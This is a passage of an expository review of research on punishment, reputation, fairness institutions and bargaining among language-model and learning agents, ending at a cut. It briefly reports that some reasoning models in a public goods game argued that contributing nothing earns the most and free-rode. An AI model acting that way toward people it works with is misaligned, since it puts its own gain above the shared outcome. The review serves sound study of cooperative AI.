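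Language models may be poor at matching punishment to the severity of an offence. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents built on four models. Each observer saw one player divide 30 points with another and could pay a set price, from 0 to 9 of its own 10 points, to cut the divider's earnings to zero. People punished more often as the split became less equal and less often as the price rose. The models punished a 16–14 split nearly as readily as a 20–10 split, and price affected them less than it affected people. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the other two. A designer who wants graded sanctions would do better to set the scale in code and use the model only to judge what happened.

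### Who pays for punishment?

The deterrence condition leaves out the punisher's costs. In most experiments, a player pays 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps its 20 tokens. One contributor spends 5 to take 15, which is more than the free rider gained. If the free rider then contributes 20 in the next round, each of the others earns 8 more. The punisher is 3 ahead, while the two who didn't punish are 8 ahead. Each contributor would therefore prefer that another one punish, and if they all wait, nobody does. This second-order free-rider problem is worse among strangers who never meet again, because the punisher loses 5 and gets nothing back.

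A dislike of having less than others does not necessarily make an agent willing to punish. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, a lone contributor that spends 1 token to take 3 from the free rider closes the gap between them by 2, but falls 1 behind each of the other two contributors. Its total disadvantage stays the same and it is a token poorer. If the other two each spend a token as well, the third gains by joining them only when α + β is above 1.5, where α is the weight on having less than others and β the weight on having more. In the Harvest game that Hughes and colleagues used, spending 1 point fined the target 50, so even a weak aversion to having less made it worthwhile to punish alone. This probably helps explain why one such agent made a large difference there.

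*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reviews several ways to encourage group members to punish cheats. A group can punish members who fail to do so, but then someone must punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. Members can contribute to a punishment fund before the game, which reveals who won't contribute even if nobody has cheated yet. A punisher can also keep part of what it takes from a cheat, or earn a good reputation that brings better partners.

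Some evidence suggests that agents punish more when their reputation is at stake. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents punished a selfish player 64.8% of the time when others could see them and 48.9% of the time in private. But every agent without an assigned personality punished, so the designer's prompts produced much of this pattern.

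Agents that write their own rules may avoid the burden of punishing each other by leaving it to someone else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of language-model agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, all for an administrator to apply, and never proposed a rule under which one agent would give up some of its own resources to punish another.

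### Direct and third-party punishment in learning agents

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) reports that giving learning agents a way to punish often isn't enough to produce cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations suggest that the main obstacle is the punisher's payoff.

Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. In some versions, each agent starts an episode by choosing a partner based on reputation. After each round, partners can punish each other under direct punishment; under third-party punishment, uninvolved agents can punish them. Separate neural networks learn to choose partners, play and punish.

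An agent's reputation rises by 1 when it cooperates and falls by 1 when it defects. It rises by 2 when the agent punishes a defector and falls by 3 when the agent punishes a cooperator. The punisher loses 10 and the target loses 3, but an agent that punishes a defector also gets a reward. The researchers tried two sizes of reward.

| Reward for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | Outcome |
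|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | No population learned to punish, and cooperation failed |
| 12 | +2 | Every population learned to cooperate |

Partner choice and reputation did not make up for a net loss of 3 from punishing. They helped only once punishing was profitable in itself. A real system would have to fund most of the reward from another source, because a fine of 3 covers only a quarter of a reward of 12.

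With the larger reward, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But that combination produced the lowest total earnings, while direct punishment with partner choice produced the highest.

The difference came from punishing cooperators. Punishing a defector lowers the pair's total reward by 1, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. Punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Under direct punishment, agents began by punishing cooperators and defectors alike, but defection stayed common for about 350 episodes, which gave them enough practice to learn to punish only defectors. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread so early that agents saw few defectors to learn from, and they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. The combined system also gave agents twice as many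 chances to punish cooperators.

These agents had advantages that most real ones lack. The environment decided correctly who deserved punishment, and everyone knew everyone's true reputation.

### How punishment and a sense of fairness could evolve together

A designer can reward agents for punishing cheats, but people often punish without a reward. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) simulates how this behaviour might have evolved. Its agents play a public goods game. Each has a contribution level, a willingness to punish and a preference about how its results compare with other agents'. Agents adjust their behaviour as they learn, unfit agents die, and new agents inherit traits from the survivors, with random changes.

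The punishment is graded. After each round, an agent spends

k × (own contribution − other's contribution)

on punishing each member that gave less than it did, and each unit spent takes 3 from the target. The willingness to punish, k, evolves. If k is 0.1 and three players give 20 while the fourth gives 10, each of the three spends 1 and the fourth loses 9. With the return of 0.4 used above, it gained only 6 by holding back. If only one player punished, it would lose 3 and still come out ahead.

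Hetzer and Sornette distinguish inequality aversion, which depends only on how agents' payments compare, from inequity aversion in a narrower sense, which depends on how payment compares with effort, much like Adams's ratio. If one agent does 70% of the work on a project, another does 30%, and each receives half the payment, only inequity aversion gives the agent that did more work a reason to object.

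A dislike of coming off worse in the second sense won in the simulations. It spread through a population that began as selfish agents that never punished, and it produced costly punishment. The evolved level of k matched what people had spent in three laboratory experiments, although Hetzer and Sornette did not tune the model to those results. This supports the idea that the urge to punish grew out of a concern with proportion, at least among the Swiss and American students in the experiments.

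The model cannot show whether evolution would also keep punishment fair, because its agents can punish only those that gave less than they did. In the experiments, some people also punished others who had given more than they had.

### Where to punish hardest

A punisher gives up some of its own payoff for every cheat it punishes, so it loses more where cheats are common. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, studied where harsher punishment is worthwhile. Their agents live on a grid and play in overlapping groups of five. Some cooperate without punishing, some defect, and some cooperate and always impose the same fine. A fourth type doubles both the fine and the payoff it gives up to punish in groups where at least half the members cooperate. Agents tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

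Suppose a basic fine takes 0.46 from a defector and 0.4 from the punisher, and defecting gains an agent 0.5 per group. Four punishers facing one defector double their fines, so each punisher loses 0.8 and the defector loses 3.68. If a lone punisher facing four defectors doubled its fines, it would lose 3.2 and each defector would lose only 0.92. Its neighbours would see its low payoff and copy the defectors.

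In the simulations, most defectors disappeared once the fine reached about 0.46, and agents that punished harder in cooperative groups grew to about 80% of the population. When Lee and colleagues reversed the rule, so that agents punished harder where cooperation was rare, the fine had to reach about 0.54. The paper describes this 15% difference as a saving over uniform punishment, but the higher figure comes from the reversed rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where to punish harder than about how much a group would save by giving up uniform fines. With this pot multiplier, neither rule worked once the cost of punishing passed about 0.7.

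### Language models that can punish

Experiments with language models reach conflicting conclusions about punishment, partly because they test different things. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) told agents when to punish and tracked which strategies spread. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared games with and without a punishment stage.

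| | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Teo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 7 | 8, in two groups of 4 | 4 |
| Rounds | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| What decides whether an agent punishes | The model's choice | A strategy in the prompt | The model's choice |
| Loss per unit spent on punishing | 3 | 3, 6 or up to the model | 3 |
| Can agents also reward? | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison without punishment | A group that agents can join instead | None | Separate games |

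Only Teo's design can show directly whether adding punishment raises contributions.

#### Choosing a group with sanctions

In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, each agent picks a group, then decides how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The pot grows by 60% and the members share it equally. In the group with sanctions, members can then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each spent on punishment takes away 3. The prompts do not tell the agents what to aim for. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment that the researchers based theirs on.

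| Players | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
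| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The four ordinary chat models contributed more than the reasoning models, whose outputs often included the argument that giving nothing would earn the most. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run.

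Sanctions may not have caused the cooperation, because agents chose their own groups and those already inclined to cooperate may have preferred the one with sanctions. GPT-4o contributed steadily and almost never punished anyone. At medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but gave only about half its tokens. The threat of punishment may have mattered even where agents rarely carried it out, but this design can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the agents' existing habits.

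The models' preference for rewards may have increased their earnings. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. GPT-4o had the highest average payoff, 48.1 per round. At high reasoning, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards and earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

#### Strategies written into the prompt

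Warnakulasuriya and colleagues used the diner's dilemma, in which friends agree to split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Their agents, built on Llama 3 70B, had one of four strategies:

- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then cooperates from then on.
- An easy-going cooperator always orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
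- A cooperator-punisher also punishes anyone who orders the expensive meal.
- A moralist punishes defectors, those who fail to punish them, and those who let such failures pass.

After each meal, an agent compares its score with that of another agent chosen at random, and may copy that agent's strategy. If the other agent is 3 points ahead, the chance of copying is about 95%.

| Loss to the target for each point the punisher spends | Two of eight start as reluctant cooperators | Three of eight start as reluctant cooperators |
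|---|---|---|
| Up to the model | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
| 3 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 6 | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

When the prompt did not specify the size of the penalties, the model apparently chose ones too small to make defection unprofitable. When the prompt did specify it, the strategies that punish won. The model followed its assigned strategy without error, so the experiment shows that the payoffs favour punishers under this copying rule, not that a language model would choose to punish. Each cell of the table also comes from only one run.

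#### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo ran the four-player game described at the start of this section with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. The table gives the average contribution in the last round.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People in earlier experiments | 3.0 | 15.2 |
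| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Part of the contrast with people comes from how the models behaved without punishment (first column). Their contributions stayed level or rose, whereas people's usually collapse, so punishment had less room to raise the models' contributions.

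The models also often punished the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Calling the points "deductions" or "fees" instead of "punishment" made no consistent difference. Teo treats the results on who was punished as provisional because they changed with the wording. The program that read the models' answers counted unreadable ones as zero, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher.

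Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found much the same in a nearly identical game with a wider range of open models. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the starting tokens. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishing, and did not change in the two that never punished. These are correlations between models, but together with Teo's results they make it doubtful that people's response to punishment carries over to language model agents.

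Prompts can matter as much as the rules. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which also used a public goods game with a punishment stage, telling agents to maximise their final earnings left contributions near zero. Results from agents with no stated goal may therefore not hold for agents whose owners have told them to make money.

### Mistakes, retaliation and waste

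Punishment uses up part of what cooperation produces, even when it deters cheats. In the four-player game, full contribution creates 48 more tokens per round than no contribution. A punisher that spends 5 tokens to remove 15 from another player destroys 20. If observers wrongly punish each of four honest contributors in 5% of rounds, the group loses an average of 4 tokens per round. At 20%, it loses 16, a third of the gain from cooperating. Checking evidence before punishing is worthwhile if it saves the group more tokens than it costs.

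People sometimes retaliate against those who punish them. Teo tested whether agents that had received more punishment in one round punished more in the next, and found almost no connection. But the agents in that game did not know who had punished them, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new labels every round, so neither experiment could show revenge against a particular punisher. Anonymity protects punishers but also keeps them from earning a reputation for punishing justly, which is one remedy for second-order free riding.

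### Cooperation that leaves a group out

Reputation systems punish mainly by withholding help, so it matters a lot how they judge a refusal to help. Smit and Santos (2024) studied this in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, using the same kind of donation game as Zhu and colleagues. A norm labels the donor good or bad after each decision. The table shows four well-known norms.

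| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Under Image Scoring, an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation, which discourages agents from punishing cheats. Simple Standing and Stern Judging avoid this by treating the refusal as justified. Under Shunning, an agent with a bad reputation can restore it only by helping an agent with a good one, so a single mistake may be hard to repair.

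Smit and Santos then divided the agents into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10% that differed only in their label. A norm could judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups, and agents could consider the label when deciding whom to help. Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group, assuming agents and observers each made errors 1% of the time.

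In 96 of the stable combinations, at least some agents helped others. In 68 of these, the majority discriminated by group and the minority never helped anyone. In the clearest case, majority members help only each other. If agents meet at random and make no errors, the donor and recipient both belong to the majority in 81% of meetings, so donors help 81% of the time but never help the minority. A designer who measured only the cooperation rate would think the system was working well.

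The minority could not fix this alone, since no stable combination had a cooperating minority alongside a majority that always refused. The norms that supported both high cooperation and equal treatment used Simple Standing or Stern Judging within and between groups.

Even when fair cooperation was stable in theory, agents did not always learn it. Smit and Santos used reinforcement learning to train 50 agents, 45 of them in the majority group. Several norms that should have supported fair cooperation produced less cooperation, less fairness or both. Stern Judging came close to the prediction when the benefit of help was ten times its cost. When the benefit was smaller, success depended on how many agents initially helped those with a good reputation, regardless of group.

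## What can agents do when they disagree about what is fair?

Suppose one agent puts 6 units into a joint project, another puts in 4, and the pot comes to 20. The larger contributor asks for 12, in proportion to what it gave. The smaller contributor thinks each should get 10. Each claim follows a reasonable fairness rule, so neither agent is cheating, and punishing cheats doesn't help resolve the disagreement. The agents could join an institution that decides for them, adapt to each other's principles, or keep their own principles and turn down some offers.

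### An institution that weighs several principles

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1966 that no single principle is enough for a just distribution. He listed seven that earlier thinkers had relied on and called them canons: equality, need, ability, effort, productivity, social utility, and supply and demand. In his view, justice means treating people according to their legitimate claims. To do that, someone has to work out which canons apply to a case, how to combine them and how to settle conflicts between them.

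In *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013) turned these steps into rules that software agents can carry out. Their agents share a pool of resources, and none generates as much as it needs. In each round, an agent states its demand, puts resources into the pool, receives an allocation and takes resources out. It can cheat by holding resources back, exaggerating its needs or taking more than its allocation. Nobody can inspect an agent's internal state, so the rules use only observable behaviour.

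Each canon becomes a ranking of the agents. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, list the records behind each one.

| Canon | Agents that rank highest |
|---|---|
| Equality (three rankings) | Those with the smallest average allocation, the fewest allocations or the lowest satisfaction |
| Need | Those with the smallest average demand |
| Productivity | Those that have put the most into the pool on average |
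| Effort | Those that have been members for the most rounds |
| Social utility | Those that have served longest as head, the agent that runs the allocation |
| Supply and demand | Those that have most often taken exactly what they were due |

The system leaves out ability, which has no clear meaning in this game. Some of its measures of the other criteria are imprecise. Putting small demands first discourages agents from exaggerating their needs, but it also puts agents with truly large needs last. Counting rounds of membership as effort rewards long-standing members even if they have been idle.

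The system then combines the canons' rankings of the agents using a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place in a ranking. With three agents, first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. The system multiplies the points from each canon by that canon's weight and adds them up for each agent. The following example has three canons with equal weights.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
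|---|---|---|---|
| Points from canon 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Points from canon 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Points from canon 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted score | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Agent 3 goes to the front of the queue, followed by agent 2 and then agent 1. The head meets each request in full until the pool runs out. If the pool holds 0.9 units, agent 3 wants 0.5 and agent 2 wants 0.4, agent 1 gets nothing this round.

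#### How the agents adjust the weights

After each round, the agents vote on the canons, again by a Borda count. Each agent prefers the canon that gave it the most points, and tied canons split the Borda points for their places.

| | Canon 1 | Canon 2 | Canon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's vote | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 2's vote | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3's vote | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

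The average total is 6. Canon 1 scored below it and loses weight, canon 3 scored above it and gains weight, and canon 2's weight stays the same.

In these votes, the agents express their self-interest rather than a view about justice. Agent 1 is already last, and the only canon that favours it now has less weight. If the weights moved from one third each to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, agent 1's score would fall from 1.67 to 1.60. Agent 1 can still recover, because an agent that has just received nothing moves up under the equality canon in the next round.

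An agent can also manipulate the Borda count by registering false names. Suppose two of three equally weighted canons rank agent X above agent Y, and the third ranks Y above X. If last place earns one point and each higher place earns one more, X leads by 5 points to 4. If Y then registers two more identities that every canon ranks directly below it, Y leads by 10 points to 9. The institution therefore has to control who joins.

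#### Ostrom's principles as code

Control of membership is the first of Ostrom's eight principles for managing shared resources:

1. The community defines clearly who may use the resource.
2. Its rules suit local conditions.
3. The people affected by the rules help to choose and change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated.
6. Members can resolve disputes quickly and cheaply.
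7. Outside authorities respect the community's right to govern itself.
8. Larger systems consist of smaller, local ones.

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, expresses six of these principles as rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language that describes how actions change facts over time. A computer can run these rules to work out what each agent may do at any moment.

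Under the rules, once the vote is over, the head has the power to allocate resources to any member but has permission to serve only the agent at the front of the queue. An allocation out of turn therefore takes effect even though it breaches them.

Pitt and colleagues describe a round in which agent p was due 0.404 units and took 0.535. Agent g was due 0.409 but found only 0.278 left, so it was short by the extra 0.131 that p had taken. When g reported this, the rules gave the head the power to sanction p and to monitor more often.

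### Did the institution survive cheating?

Pitt and colleagues describe three sets of simulations, the first of which tested control of membership. Agents elected a gatekeeper and a monitor, and every member had to contribute at least the previous round's average. Either the monitor alone or a jury of members could expel a member that gave less. Even when agents initially complied only 20% of the time, groups eventually formed in which nearly everyone complied. This was partly because the model made agents more likely to comply whenever most of their group had done so.

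In the second set, the group took the resources for monitoring from the pool. Without a limit on monitoring, frequent cheating led the agents to monitor more and more until nothing remained to share. Tolerating a little cheating often depleted the pool less than trying to catch all of it, and harsher sanctions did not necessarily help groups that were mostly honest.

The third set tested canons with adjustable weights on a mixed population of compliant and non-compliant agents. It compared them with canons with fixed weights, random allocation and rations set by the constrained equal awards rule. Only the canons with adjustable weights produced a group that lasted and benefited its compliant members. Compliant agents preferred this group when they could choose.

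Allocations in single rounds under these canons were very unequal, because the queue gives some agents everything they ask for and others nothing. Over many rounds the inequalities largely cancelled out. Pitt and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient of each agent's total allocation divided by its total demand. That measure favours one view of fairness, and a supporter of proportional reward could reasonably reject it, because it ignores contribution and makes an agent that exaggerates its demands look neglected.

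Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis conclude from their simulations that Ostrom's principles are necessary and sufficient for institutions of this kind to last. Simulations of agents that follow preset probabilities cannot establish such a general claim, but they do show that the principles can be implemented in code and that monitoring must not use too many resources.

An institution also leaves room for disagreement, because the agents must still agree on how it will decide what is fair. Pitt and Mertzani accept that their method is objectively fair only if everyone agrees on the legitimate claims and on how the weights should change. The two agents in the opening example cannot start an institution unless they first agree to let a vote decide between 12 and 10.

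### Why separately trained agents fail to agree

Two companies may train negotiating agents separately and let them first meet in a real deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents have learned different fairness principles. It describes a principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the whole group.

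In the simplest game, two agents each choose B or S. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If they match, the payoffs are as follows.

| Both choose | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B or S by a shared coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that wants the largest total payoff chooses B, one that cares most about the worse-off agent chooses S, and one that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, prefers the coin toss. Stastny and colleagues call this an asymmetric bargaining problem. Both agents gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements, and the payoffs are not mirror images. If B gave the agents 3 and 2 and S gave them 2 and 3, a coin toss would be the best choice under every welfare function that treats the agents impartially.

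Impartiality rules out some claims. No impartial welfare function ranks payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10, so an agent that insists on 1 and 11 simply wants more for itself.

The choice of units can also cause disagreement. If we measure agent 2's payoffs in units half as large, its numbers double, so B gives the agents 4 and 2 and S gives them 2 and 4. The totals are now equal, and the coin toss, which gives each agent 3, becomes the best option for the worse-off agent. Only the Nash choice is the same on both scales. Two agents could therefore use the same formula and still disagree because their owners measure benefits differently.

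#### Results of the training

Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods designed to produce cooperation. In one, an agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. In the other, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish partners that depart from the first.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary version of the Coins game, agents cooperated well even with partners from separate training runs. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same welfare function and much worse with partners that had a different one.

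The tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different principle for cheating. In an asymmetric version of Coins, the two agents must act together to collect some coins, and one gains more from them than the other. An inequality-averse agent expects the one that gains less to sometimes take an extra coin for itself. A partner trained to maximise the total reward treats this as cheating and retaliates.

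#### Norm-adaptive policies

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different principles in different circumstances. Their version gives the agent a list of acceptable welfare functions and works in three steps.

1. The agent starts with one function from its list.
2. If its partner seems to follow a different function, the agent draws again from the list.
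3. If the partner's behaviour is a betrayal and not just a different principle, the agent punishes it.

The table shows the results from the asymmetric Coins game. A score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two principles, and a score of 0 means cooperation failed.

| First agent's list | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
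| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different principles caused a collapse in only one of the two arrangements, probably because the agents conflict only when the less favoured agent believes it may take extra coins and its partner disagrees. If the beliefs are reversed, the less favoured agent never takes the extra coins its partner would allow, so there is nothing to punish. In the arrangement that collapsed, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first agent flexible raised it to 0.91.

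A flexible agent is at a disadvantage because it ends up following a rigid partner's principle. An owner who wants better terms therefore has a reason to list only one acceptable principle for its agent. If every owner does this, agents with different principles will again be unable to agree.

Refusing to be exploited also limits what the agents can earn together. In the B and S game, suppose agent 1 was trained to maximize the total payoff and agent 2 to maximize the payoff of the worse-off agent, and each strategy is the best reply to a partner with the same principle. Agent 1 can't earn more than 2 against agent 2's strategy, and agent 2 can't earn more than 1 against agent 1's. Together they get at most 3, but they would have got 4 or 5 if they had shared either principle. Stastny and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which holds even if the agents can talk to each other.

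All of these agents knew each other's rewards exactly. Companies that negotiate for money have good reason to hide their rewards, which would make it harder to tell whether the other side follows a different fairness principle or is just greedy.

### Can language models settle it by debate?

Language models can at least explain their principles to each other. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of them debate how to share a hospital's three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three weekly surgery slots, and limited drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One model in each pair received reference documents on one of six ethical theories. The other had no assigned theory or was told to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need.

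Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates with Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models from 2024. In each of three rounds, the models proposed allocations, gave reasons and criticised each other's proposals. The table shows how well each model's final allocation served the worst-off patient, measured as the fraction of the needed kinds of care that patient received.

| First model's theory | First model | Partner with no theory | First model | Biased partner |
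|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (best total outcome) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Egalitarian (least inequality) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Rawlsian (help the worst-off) | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the disadvantaged) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Care ethics (extra weight for the vulnerable) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness emerges from the debate, because the final joint allocation can meet standards that neither model met alone. These scores only weakly support this claim, because they belong to separate allocations that were still far apart after three rounds. The hospital would need another rule to choose between them. The models with an ethical theory also gave the worst-off patient less when their partner was biased, so each model influenced the other.

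The models did not follow their assigned theories closely either. The Rawlsian model should have done best for the worst-off patient, but the prioritarian one did better. The prioritarian model also scored higher than the utilitarian one on expected survival, 5.54 to 5.17. A partner that inferred a model's principle from its proposals, as a norm-adaptive agent must, could easily get it wrong. The scores are rough, because one hour of nursing counts as meeting a patient's need for nursing, however many hours that patient requires.

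Chaki and colleagues attribute the models' lack of full agreement to Arrow's theorem, but the theorem does not prevent two particular agents from agreeing on one allocation. The failure to agree therefore needs another explanation. According to the theorem, no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that the order of two options must not depend on a third, and the Borda count violates it in the example with false names.

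### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

When talking fails, an obvious compromise is to split the difference. In the opening example, the larger contributor would get 11, halfway between 12 and 10, and the smaller one would get 9. But if the larger contributor knows this will happen, it can claim that 16 is fair and get 13.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests a compromise that avoids this problem. An agent may accept a worse deal than the one it considers fair, but only if that deal is also worse for the other side.

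His example is a prisoner's dilemma over four rounds. Full cooperation gives each agent 12 and no cooperation gives each 8. You consider 12 each fair, but the other agent sincerely thinks that you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you accept that, you reward others for adopting convenient views of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent, because it would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. The other agent can also accept these terms, because you get less than the 11 it thought you deserved. Both of you still do better than 8.

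#### Accepting with a calculated probability

Yudkowsky later applied the same idea to the ultimatum game by having the responder refuse splits it considers unfair with some probability. Suppose the larger contributor proposes the split and the smaller contributor, the responder, thinks 10 each is fair. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. When the proposer asks for 12, the responder accepts with a probability just under 10/12, or about 83%. The proposer then gets slightly less than 10 on average, when it could have had 10 for certain by offering an equal split.

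The responder subtracts slightly more from the probability as demands increase, so larger demands always do worse. The table uses deductions of 1, 2 and 3 percentage points.

| Proposer asks for | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 82.3% | 9.88 | 6.59 | 3.53 |
| 14 | 69.4% | 9.72 | 4.17 | 6.11 |
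| 16 | 59.5% | 9.52 | 2.38 | 8.10 |

A responder that always refused any offer below 10 would also make overclaiming pointless, but it would lose the whole pot over a small difference of opinion. A responder that uses the calculated probability rejects a demand for 10.5 only about 5% of the time.

The right probability of accepting an unfair demand depends on what the proposer gets if the deal fails. If a refusal returned each agent's original input, the proposer would get its 6 back. Accepting a demand for 12 with a probability of 10/12 would then give the proposer 11 on average, so it would gain by overclaiming. To make overclaiming a loss, the responder would have to accept less than two thirds of the time. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a worse deal with one seller does not hurt a buyer much if the buyer can get the same offer next door.

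The proposer needs the same protection against a stubborn responder. If a responder insists on 14, a proposer that always gives in rewards the demand. The proposer can instead offer 14 with a probability just under 10/14, and otherwise make an offer that the responder will refuse.

#### What sincere disagreement costs

The method can't distinguish an agent that honestly believes in proportional reward from one that is just greedy, so honest agents also lose out when they disagree. The table below compares the possible outcomes, leaving out the small deductions.

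| What happens | Larger contributor | Smaller contributor | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept proportional reward | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Both accept equal division | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Larger contributor asks for 12, and the other accepts 10/12 of the time | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Smaller contributor asks for 10, and the other accepts 8/10 of the time | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Each gets what the other thinks it deserves | 10 | 8 | 2 |

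In the third row, the smaller contributor averages 6.67, although it could have had 8 by accepting every time. It gives up the difference so that other agents will not learn to ask for more than it considers fair. This makes sense if it will meet many agents that know its policy, but much less sense if it will make only one deal.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested the last row in a reply to Yudkowsky. It wastes less, and both agents do at least as well as in either of the rows with refusals. But each agent's opinion affects only the other's payoff, so the larger contributor could declare that the smaller one deserves only 2 and still get its own 10. A spiteful agent could harm others without losing anything, and any agent could threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version prevents this by making an agent lose something whenever it takes a harsher view of what the other deserves. The penalty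 can be very small, which brings the result close to Armstrong's.

Both versions leave part of the pot unused, which tempts the agents to renegotiate. If they expect to renegotiate, the threat of waste no longer deters them, and whoever holds out longer may get the remainder.

#### The formal version

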